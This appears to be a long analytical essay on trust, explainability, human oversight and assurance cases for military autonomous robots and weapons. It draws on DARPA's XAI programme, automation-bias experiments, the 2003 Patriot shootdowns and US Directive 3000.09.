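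*Do What You Say* (2025) defines a simpler mismatch, between the written plan and the physical outcome of the actions. A vehicle might write "pass to the left of the rock" and then drive into it, which anyone watching can detect. An unfaithful reason is harder to detect because the vehicle does what it announced, but for a different reason from the one it gave. The difference appears only when the actual cause is missing or occurs somewhere new.

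### DARPA's programme

The largest military effort on this subject was DARPA's Explainable AI programme. It began in 2016, according to *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), and the research ended in 2021. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that its goal was to create systems that end users can understand and appropriately trust. DARPA (2025) says explanations should teach users, among other things, when the system fails and how it will behave in future, both of which concern predictability.

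The programme's studies had about 12,700 participants, about 10,800 of whom did the experiments unsupervised, for example online. According to Turek's summary, users preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for users to need them. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly helpful in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse.

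The programme also used explanation methods to correct the software. One technique compared the parts of an image that led to a decision with the evidence the network had used in training. It raised accuracy on a set of similar-looking aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%, removing about one error in nine.

Druce and colleagues learned most from failing to explain the behaviour of an agent they had trained by reinforcement learning to play the video game Amidar. The agent seemed to dodge enemies skilfully, and they wanted to say things like "it turned west to avoid the enemy". But its reactions to altered situations made no sense, and its score collapsed when they removed the enemies or marked part of the board as already visited. The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met, so there was no general reason behind them. A developer looking for faults would count the failed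 explanation as a success, because it exposed a problem that good scores had hidden.

In their final study, people played a StarCraft II mini-game and could hand one of two squads to an AI. The team had planted failures in the AI, such as "fail if an enemy is in the bottom-left quarter and the number of marines is odd", so that it did badly in about a third of the rounds. Before the explanations, the researchers found no evidence that players' understanding or performance had improved significantly. After a guided session with replays and counterfactuals, both improved. Players got better at choosing when to use the AI, and some lured enemies out of the bottom-left quarter so that it would not fail.

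This is good evidence that explanations can help people foresee behaviour, which is what a commander needs them for. But the planted faults followed short rules, so they could be explained briefly and correctly. A real network's failures may not follow any rule that fits in a sentence. Players also had time to study recordings, and some still rejected correct explanations because they thought no human would fail that way. Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler and less capable AI may make a better teammate than a complex one.

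### What explanations do to people's decisions

An explanation can help an operator accept correct outputs and still do harm by making her accept wrong ones. Suppose she accepts or rejects each label. If the software is right with probability r, and she accepts a share c of its correct labels and a share w of its wrong ones, she decides correctly with probability

A = rc + (1 − r)(1 − w)

A fluent explanation might raise the share of the software's correct answers that an operator accepts from 80% to 95%, and the share of its wrong answers that she accepts from 50% to 75%. In familiar conditions, where the software is right 90% of the time, her accuracy would rise from 77% to 88%. If the software is right only 25% of the time, as the Air Force's missile detector was on unfamiliar data, her accuracy would fall from about 58% to 43%. The explanation helps when the software is right more than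 62.5% of the time and harms when it is right less often, and the operator may not know which is the case.

Experiments have found that explanations can persuade people even when the AI is wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people gave up their own answer for the AI's. With written explanations, people without AI experience switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with AI experience did better with written explanations, switching in 51.1% of cases when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. With bar charts, however, they switched more often when the AI was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%).

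*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on alerts about attacks on drone networks. The 57 participants, who had some knowledge of AI, each reviewed 20 alerts, six of which the AI got wrong. One group got no explanation, another got a dashboard of charts, and the third got a chatbot that put the same analysis into words.

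| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Justified switches to the AI's answer | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Justified refusals to switch | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

The bottom row covers cases where a participant's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. In these cases, participants using the chatbot kept their correct answer only about one time in nine. Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy, but the gain is less impressive than it looks because a participant who accepted every AI verdict would have scored 0.70. Accuracy with the chatbot was barely higher than that, though participants rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard.

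Other designs have worked better. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with an automated adviser that was right 75% of the time. Showing how the adviser had made its calculations improved their decisions about when to follow it, but showing its confidence did not. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports that such information had a small to medium effect in earlier studies, of 0.43 standard deviations. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* cites a meta-analysis of 89 experiments that found fewer errors and faster work overall, but possibly more over-reliance when the model was wrong.

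These participants were mostly students or other civilians. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a close replica of a real targeting aid. According to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the personnel tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage, and explanations reduced this aversion and made their evaluations more thoughtful. Reducing aversion is good only if the recommendations are sound. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets also showed better-calibrated trust than the public, so results from civilians may overstate the danger. But accepting a bad recommendation in an experiment has no lethal consequences, and an officer under fire has less time to think.

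Robot studies often measure trust instead of correct decisions. In *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), 30 people watched a mobile robot, and explanations raised their trust by 16.7% and their understanding by 23.3%. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that would not help right away. Trust fell about equally with and without an explanation, but recovered better with one. This could matter when a military vehicle refuses an order because somebody is lying on the track, since soldiers who get no reason may stop using it. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), trust in an assistive robot had a correlation of 0.949 with satisfaction with its explanations, so a false explanation that satisfies people would presumably raise their trust as well.

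The AI's reliability was fixed in the drone-network and vehicle-choice experiments, but for a soldier it may drop without warning when conditions change. *From Transparency to Trust*, a doctoral project on object detection for defence, describes a planned experiment on over-reliance when the AI's reliability changes.

### Should armies require explanations?

The ICRC's proposed ban extends to weapons whose effects users cannot explain. A stricter position holds that nobody should use a learned robot whose behaviour they cannot explain. The argument for it goes like this:

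1. A commander may use a robot that can kill only if she has good reason to expect acceptable behaviour on this mission.
2. A record of past performance gives her such a reason only if it carries over to today's conditions.
3. To know whether it carries over, she must know why the robot behaves as it does.
4. Nobody can explain the behaviour of most learned robots well enough for this.
5. She may therefore not use them.

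The first two premises are hard to deny, and the usual reply disputes the third. Armies have long relied on dogs to find explosives, though no handler can say exactly what a dog detects or how. Handlers trust a dog because it finds hidden samples in test after test. If the test conditions match the mission and there are enough trials, the results predict how it will perform, even without an explanation. Demanding an explanation could even cause more deaths, if it led an army to choose an understandable robot that hits more bystanders over an opaque one that hits fewer. Druce, interviewed in JED's *Speed Alone Won't Bridge the AI Trust Gap* (2025), says a brilliant AI move that no expert understood is "kind of hard to trust". Someone who favours testing would answer that a hundred more successes should make the AI easier to trust.

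I think this reply wins for familiar conditions and fails for unfamiliar ones.

Suppose two supply vehicles have each completed 3,000 clean journeys on sand. Engineers then discover that one finds the edge of the track by colour, and the other by small differences in height that its lidar measures. A light snowfall will hide the colours but leave much of the height difference, so a commander in Norway has a reason to prefer the lidar vehicle. She could not have learned this from any number of desert trials.

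But the explanation has to be correct, and it has to hold in snow, where a network may respond to features that made no difference on sand. Engineers can partly check this by recolouring recorded images or flattening the lidar data and seeing which vehicle loses the track. Thirty journeys in real snow would be better evidence than the explanation or the recordings, but the explanation gives engineers a reason to test in snow before they spend a month testing in dust.

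When there is no time for trials, an explanation of a robot's behaviour can more easily justify holding the robot back than deploying it. Finding that a vehicle depends on colour is a strong reason not to use it in snow. Finding no such dependence is only weak evidence of safety, because the vehicle may depend on something nobody thought to look for. An army could reasonably require developers to search for these dependencies in every robot, but require a convincing explanation of its behaviour only if the robot will be used outside its tested conditions. A drone that selects targets among civilians would need such an explanation, because trials cannot cover everything it may encounter. Few developers could supply one today, and a written reason for the drone's choice may have nothing to do with how it chose.

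## Handing control back to a human

Developers can rarely explain a learning-based robot's behavior well enough to rule out surprises, so armies often rely on a person who can step in when the robot goes wrong. The protection that person provides depends on what they have to do and how much time they have to do it.

### Four human roles

A person may approve each action before the robot carries it out. For example, a drone proposes a target and attacks only if the operator agrees. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls this in-the-loop control. In on-the-loop control, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can veto its actions. A person may also do other work until an alarm signals that she must take over, as when a supply vehicle gets stuck and alerts its remote driver. Finally, a commander can set limits before the mission, such as an area, a duration and the permitted types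 of target, and take no part in individual decisions.

Approval and veto differ most when nobody answers. Suppose a drone's radio link works 70% of the time, and an operator with a working link stops 80% of wrong attacks. If every attack needs her approval, a wrong one goes ahead only when the link works and she misses the mistake:

0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

If she only has a veto, a wrong attack goes ahead unless the link works and she catches the mistake:

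1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44

About three times as many wrong attacks get through when a human can only veto a drone's attacks as when a human must approve them. But a drone that needs approval abandons 30% of its correct attacks because the link to the human is down, so jamming gives an army a strong reason to use a veto instead, or no human decision at all.

### What a takeover requires

For a person to rescue a robot in trouble, five things have to happen in sequence:

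1. A monitor or a person notices the problem.
2. The link carries the alarm to the operator and her commands back.
3. She understands the situation.
4. Enough time remains for her action to make a difference.
5. She has the skill to choose the right action and the authority to take it.

Suppose the alarm works with a chance of 0.9 and the link with a chance of 0.7, and the operator responds correctly in time with a chance of 0.8, which covers the last three steps. If these chances are independent, the fallback succeeds with a chance of

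0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50

Each part works most of the time, but the whole sequence works only about half the time. Improving the weakest part, the radio link, helps most. A better radio that made the link work 90% of the time would raise the overall success rate to 65%, while a perfect alarm would raise it only to 56%.

The chances are not really independent. Jamming cuts the link and can also block satellite navigation, which the monitor may need, and leave the operator with an old picture of the surroundings. The monitor may miss a new kind of obstacle because the training data did not include it, and the obstacle may then puzzle the operator, who has never seen one either. The table shows how the same three averages might arise if jamming affects 30% of the occasions when a robot needs help.

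| | No jamming (70% of occasions) | Jamming (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm works | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Link works | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Correct response in time | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Fallback succeeds | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.61 |

The overall success rate is higher than 50% because the failures tend to occur on the same occasions. But this gives a commander little reassurance, since the fallback almost never works under jamming, and the enemy decides when to jam. Trials on a test range without jamming would show a success rate of 86%.

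### The Patriot shootdowns

One of the best-documented failures of human supervision involved Patriot, an American air-defence missile system with no learned components. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

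The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The computer's criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio relay, and its crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. The poor connection may also explain why they had not loaded the codes for a second identification check.

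The crew had about a minute to decide according to the British inquiry, but less than 10 seconds according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The two may have started counting at different moments. Even a minute is a short time to question a computer one has learned to trust, and the army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

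After this accident, commanders had their units keep the launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look before anything fired. The rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries would fire by themselves once the launchers were ready. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, so the interceptor's seeker locked on to the F-18.

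The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft amounted to roughly one per 20,000 sorties, but they were 18% of the 11 engagements made by American Patriot units. A person watching the screen had a similar problem to the operator whose monitor gives mostly false alarms, but with hardly any time to check.

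The Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since eight of the nine interceptions worked and the ninth probably did. It blamed the shootdowns partly on operating the system largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control. Hawley traces the problem further back. Earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include these warnings, and the army put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

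Hawley has a stake in this explanation, because he warned the army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. However, the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training and the trust it encouraged. When the army later tested an updated version of the software, Hawley observed that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent.

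### Attention and takeover time

Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley says people find it very hard to stay vigilant for long when nothing unusual happens, and he considers it unrealistic to expect this of anyone who monitors an automated system. Months without a fault also make operators complacent, so they skip checks.

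When something goes wrong, people who have only been monitoring take longer to notice it and act correctly than people already in control. They may also have lost some of the skill they need. Freedburg (2017) blames deaths involving Patriot missiles, Tesla cars and Airbus jets on operators who could not switch quickly enough from monitoring the system to directing it.

A delay of a few seconds can make a takeover pointless. At 20 km/h, the supply vehicle covers 56 metres in 10 seconds. If the alarm sounds when the vehicle is 30 metres from a ditch and the operator needs 10 seconds to understand the situation, the vehicle will be in the ditch before she touches the controls. Greater driving skill would not help unless she also understood the situation faster.

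Operators may catch a smaller share of a robot's mistakes as it becomes more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a vehicle makes a dangerous mistake on one journey in 100, and its operator catches 80% of them. One journey in 500 then ends badly. If developers reduce the mistakes to one journey in 1,000 but the operator now catches only 30%, about one journey in 1,400 ends badly. The vehicle is about three times safer, but an army that assumed the operator would still catch 80% would expect it to be ten times safer, with one bad journey in 5,000.

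### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then gave a verdict, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its verdict was right.

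Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they switched after AI advice depended on their knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI. In the study's statistical model, people with the least switched 20% of the time, people in the middle up to 25%, and people with the most 16%. People who had got every practice round right switched in 18% of rounds with AI advice, while those who had got every one wrong switched in more than 25%.

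A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more willing to follow it, but switching is not always a mistake. The average participant got 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to an extensively tested adviser. The switching rates measure all reliance on the advice, only part of which was excessive.

In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 of the original participants who were also young and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Only about half the trials included wrong advice. In those trials, the estimated rates were about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets, after adjustment for differences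 such as practice scores.

The cadets also paid more attention to how much the adviser had been tested. They switched nearly twice as often when it had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in testing, while comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Military training may explain this, but so might the fact that the cadets volunteered, or that they did the task three years after the public, when AI had become much more familiar.

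The paper also reports that the two groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 45.1% and 44.4% of trials. These figures are hard to interpret because only about half of all trials had correct advice, so they would mean that people almost never accepted it. The count probably includes trials in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

Participants in both experiments expected to make a decision every few seconds, unlike an operator during a normal working day. Their attention therefore had no time to drift, and the researchers could not measure failures to act when the AI gave no warning. The results are better evidence about approving a drone's proposed target than about taking over a vehicle after six uneventful hours.

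### Ukrainian and American practice

According to 24 Канал, Ukraine's forces automate guidance and navigation, but a human has to make the final decision to strike. Major Danylo Polozhukho of Ukraine's 21st separate unmanned systems regiment said they do not use drones that select and hit targets without an operator. The rule also covers automatic interceptors used against Russia's Shahed attack drones, even though Shaheds carry no people.

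The operator cannot withdraw her approval once a drone is finishing an attack without a link. Polozhukho's statement is hard to reconcile with the autonomous attacks that Ukraine has reportedly carried out in occupied Crimea, unless he was speaking only for his regiment or did not count them because they were tests.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the text and reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that one chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine contrasts these with current systems, in which a human initiates the action, and adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks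 in their area.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so this need not contradict the doctrine chapter, which describes the future. But a human who monitors actions that AI has initiated is on the loop rather than in it. After the change, humans would be able to veto the AI's actions but would no longer approve them first, as in Patriot's automatic mode. Existing policy requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could permit either arrangement. A presidential memorandum has given the Pentagon 90 days to update that policy.

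### Control or blame

Supporters of human oversight argue that it can make an unpredictable weapon acceptable. A person may recognise things that a network cannot, such as a surrender or a captured truck, and refuse to attack. Somebody also has to be answerable for each attack.

Critics reply that the human is there mainly to take the blame. After the F-18 shootdown, an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unwarranted and accuses the board of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. He also writes that nobody has clearly defined the official requirement for "positive human control" over such weapons, and that in his experience it can amount to little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

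Whether the critics are right about a particular weapon depends largely on how often its operator changes the outcome. An army can measure this by inserting wrong targets into exercises and counting how many she stops. If she stops a share s of the wrong attacks that the software proposes at a rate q, the rate that remains is

q(1 − s)

When s is close to zero, the operator is responsible but provides no protection. The aircraft experiment shows how this can happen even to an attentive person. In the harder rounds, the picture hid one of the three features that identified the aircraft, so participants could not check the advice. An operator who sees only a blurred image and a label cannot check the label either.

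The exercise should also count how many of the system's correct decisions the operator overturns. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of the operator's role in air defence, examines this case along with the Patriot shootdowns and the loss of two other airliners, in 2014 and 2020.

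The critics' argument is not a good reason to remove the human, since Patriot's automatic mode would have fired at the false missile track without anyone's help. The argument does support holding people responsible for what they could control, which is very little for an operator with ten seconds. The commander who chose the mode, area and duration had more time to think, as did the officials who bought the weapon and decided how long to train its crews. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, likewise treats brittle and opaque AI as a design problem and notes that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field.

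A veto can make an unpredictable weapon acceptable only if the operator can recognise its mistakes and stop them in time. This is plausible for a slow vehicle in open desert with a good video link, but much less so for a fast drone under jamming, where the limits set before launch have to provide most of the protection.

### Designs that help

The easiest way to help an operator is to give her more time. Developers can set the alarm to sound earlier, though this causes more false alarms, and make the vehicle slow down as soon as it sounds. If the supply vehicle slows from 20 to 5 km/h, it covers the 56 metres in 40 seconds instead of 10. Where stopping is safe, it can stop and wait for her.

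She also needs few enough robots. In the earlier example, each supply vehicle raises about three alarms on its 24-minute journey, nearly all of them false. Suppose each takes the operator s = 40 seconds to check, and alarms arrive at random at a rate λ. The average wait before she turns to a new alarm is then

W = λs² / (2(1 − λs))

With ten vehicles, λ is 1.25 alarms a minute and the average wait is 100 seconds, compared with 14 seconds for five vehicles. With twelve, alarms arrive as fast as she can check them, and the queue keeps growing. The safe number of vehicles also depends on conditions. If it starts to snow and each vehicle flags 11% of situations instead of 2%, she can keep up with only two vehicles. An army that assigns five vehicles to each operator because this worked in summer will overload its operators when it snows.

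Operators need to practise handling failures as well as routine operation. The army's own inquiry criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills", and Hawley recommends hands-on practice with difficult cases, so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to check it. The Defense Science Board wanted simulations to include surprises that crews had not been briefed on. After 2003 the army began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley writes that the army did not lengthen the training much and still moved people on before they became proficient. Planting faults during routine shifts could also keep operators alert, and would provide the figures for s. The extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are the hardest to reproduce in a simulator.

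Limits on a drone's search area and duration work even if the operator is asleep or the link is dead. Suppose three civilian vehicles an hour enter each square kilometre of a district. An average of six would arrive while a drone searched four square kilometres for half an hour, compared with 0.5 while it searched one square kilometre for ten minutes. If the arrivals are independent, the smaller, shorter search raises the chance that none arrives from about 0.2% to 61%. The commander has to accept that the drone will also find fewer real targets, and its navigation has to be accurate enough to keep it inside the area.

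Limits of this kind could have protected the Tornado. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. The Ministry of Defence reports that the British inquiry called for much tighter criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile, based on the weapons Iraq actually had. Planners could have arranged both before the war, with far more than a minute to consider them.

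## Assurance cases and the decision to field a system

Before a robot enters service, an official has to decide whether the proofs, trials and safeguards together give enough reason to trust it. An assurance case sets out that reasoning in a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into three elements. The claims are what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what people have observed of the system. The argument is the set of reasons why evidence from the test conditions supports a claim about the system in use. Engineers also write down the assumptions the argument needs and any counter-evidence, such as a failed trial.

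### A case for a reconnaissance vehicle

Suppose an army has an unarmed reconnaissance vehicle that drives to a ridge, films the far side and comes back. The stated conditions are dry desert, daylight, visibility above 100 metres, a top speed of 20 km/h and an approved corridor that a few people may cross on foot. The main claim is that the vehicle hits somebody on at most one mission in 1,000. A short case might look like this:

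| Part | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver | It fails to brake for a person on at most 1 mission in 100 | 300 trial missions with people in the corridor, no failures | Real missions resemble the trials |
| Lidar | It misses a person ahead at most 1 time in 100 | 300 staged crossings, no misses | Its misses are independent of the driver's mistakes |
| Backup controller | It stops the vehicle before anything the lidar reports | Mathematical proof | The brakes slow the vehicle by at least 4 m/s² |
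| Run-time monitor | It halts the vehicle when conditions leave the stated range | Trials in dust and at dusk | The sensors register the change |
| Remote operator | She restarts a halted vehicle only when its path is clear | Exercises with planted obstacles | The video link works, and halting is safe |

The argument is that the vehicle hits someone only if the learned driver fails to brake and the lidar also misses the person. If these failures are independent, the chance of both is at most

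0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000, which is ten times better than the limit. If they always occur together, it could be as high as one in 100, which is ten times worse. Thick dust can blind the camera and the lidar at once, so the case needs the monitor to halt the vehicle in dust.

Suppose that in one of the 300 crossings the lidar missed a man lying under a camouflage net. The engineers have to record this as counter-evidence. One miss in 300 raises the upper limit for the lidar from 1% to about 1.6%. The product is then 0.016%, which would still support the main claim if the two sensors failed independently, but a camouflage net probably hides a man from the camera too. The engineers would have to improve the sensors and repeat the crossings, or restrict the vehicle to places where nobody will be lying in wait.

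The army then sends the vehicle to northern Norway in November. The proof is still valid and the trial records are still accurate, but ice on the track reduces braking to 1.5 m/s², so the assumption about the brakes no longer holds. In the desert, the vehicle needs 5.5 metres to stop from full speed, including a delay of 0.3 seconds, and the engineers added a margin of 2 metres. On ice it needs 12 metres. If the backup controller starts braking 7.5 metres from a person, the vehicle hits them at about 13 km/h. The monitor may not detect the ice, because thin ice can look like wet ground. An officer who read the list of assumptions before the move could have ordered a braking test on the first morning.

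### AMLAS

The network that detects people needs a case of its own. One method for building it is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson, Habli and others at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages:

1. Define what the component does in the vehicle and what the case will cover.
2. Turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the network. For example, "do not hit people" might become "detect a person within 20 metres in at least nine of any ten successive images".
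3. Specify, collect and check data to match, including people who are kneeling or carrying loads.
4. Train the network, and record the reasons for its design.
5. Verify the network against its requirements, using data that played no part in training.
6. Install it in the vehicle and check that it still meets them there.

For each stage, AMLAS provides a template argument that the developers complete with their evidence. If verification shows that the network misses kneeling people, they go back and correct the data. An inspector can later trace the requirement not to hit people down to the pictures of kneeling people in the data.

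AMLAS starts from safety requirements that engineers have already worked out for the whole vehicle, so it cannot make up for a requirement they missed. In the Norwegian example, the fault lies in the brakes. The network may detect the person perfectly, and even a flawless AMLAS case for the network would not reveal the brake fault.

### Putting a number on confidence

Officials might like a single figure for how much confidence a case deserves. If the conclusion needs every one of its assumptions, and c_i is the confidence in assumption i, then

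1 − Σ(1 − c_i) ≤ P(all assumptions hold) ≤ min c_i

If an assurance case rests on five assumptions, each with 95% confidence, the confidence that all five hold is between 75% and 95%. If ice lowers confidence in the brakes to 50%, that confidence drops to between 30% and 50%, and stronger evidence for the other four assumptions cannot raise it above 50%.

The formula is correct, but most of its inputs are expert opinions, and it leaves out any assumption nobody wrote down. In 2017, two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, reviewed more elaborate calculations that others had proposed and showed that these can give implausible results. They wanted further validation before anyone used such figures to decide whether to field a critical system. Until then, the simple formula is most useful for finding the weakest assumption.

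### Licences earned step by step

An army can approve a system's uses in stages. Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, proposed in 2016 that officials license autonomous systems on the basis of evidence, much as they license people. A system would first get permission for a narrow task, and each extension would require more evidence. The reconnaissance vehicle might begin on a closed range with a person following it, move to the desert corridor with an operator watching the whole journey, and later share its operator with four other vehicles.

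The comparison with people has limits. An examiner who watches a learner drive for 40 minutes in sunshine also licenses her to drive in rain, because people who can do one can usually learn to do the other. There is no similar reason to expect a network that drives well on sand to drive well on snow, so its licence should cover only the conditions for which there is evidence. Robots have one advantage over people, because a licence earned by one vehicle can apply to every identical copy until an update changes the software.

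### Bounded mission envelopes

The conditions are harder to state for AI agents, programs that choose their own intermediate steps and tools. Richard and colleagues studied agents for command and control that would process information and present commanders with options. The planning model in Scout AI's demonstration did somewhat similar work.

A review of 240 documented testing practices identified eight underlying assumptions, including that a system behaves repeatably and that evidence about it stays current. Agents weaken all eight. An agent that keeps a memory changes from week to week even if nobody updates it, and it may use sources or other agents that were not part of the test. Even if the claims are clear and the evidence is genuine, the argument connecting them no longer works.

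Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented practices do not support broad claims about how such systems behave. They think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature, such as a claim that covers only a specified range of missions, called a bounded mission envelope. For a planner like Scout AI's, the envelope might list the permitted area, tasks, machines, tools and duration. The claim would lapse if the planner used an unlisted tool. In effect, an envelope adds limits such as permitted tools to the operating conditions.

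Under the proposal, evidence would also expire under set conditions, and a named person would take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty. Officials would then keep revisiting the decision to field the system. The proposal's five scenarios are only illustrative, so it remains unclear how useful a real agent would be within an operating envelope small enough to test.

### The objection from confirmation bias

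Critics say that people who have to write an argument that a system is safe will look for evidence that supports it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that engineers should instead look for ways a system could be unsafe.

The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. Engineers had recently completed it when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after decades of flying.

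Defenders of assurance cases reply that people bring this bias to every kind of evidence, including test reports. Critics can at least see from a written case which assumptions to attack, and some methods require its authors to list possible rebuttals and answer them. I find this convincing only where a critic with enough time, data and authority reads the case. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, whom Haddon-Cave also criticised. An army could test its reviewers, as it can test its operators, by planting errors in assurance cases and counting how many they find.

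### What the American directive requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It does not explicitly require an assurance case, but it requires many of the same things. Weapons must undergo "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation". Verification checks whether developers built what the specification describes, and validation checks whether the result suits its purpose.

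This work, together with realistic trials and training, must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon functions as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or get more input from its operator. Testers must analyse unanticipated behaviour and, after each software change, check that critical safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the environment that require new tests.

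A weapon that can select and engage targets without further human action normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. If the army wants to use an approved weapon in a substantially different environment, it may need both approvals again. The reconnaissance vehicle's move to Norway is the kind of change this rule covers, but the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so the vehicle's safety would depend on other rules.

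Some weapons are also exempt from the senior review. One exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons, such as drones that home in on a target the operator has picked, and it would cover most of the AI guidance used in Ukraine. Another, for supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden attacks, would probably cover Patriot's automatic mode. Both kinds of weapon must still pass the tests. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review.

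The directive gives no figure for "sufficient confidence". It calls for officials to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. One official might accept one wrong attack in 1,000 and another might demand one in a million, and both could say they had followed the directive.

### The order to rewrite it

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December.

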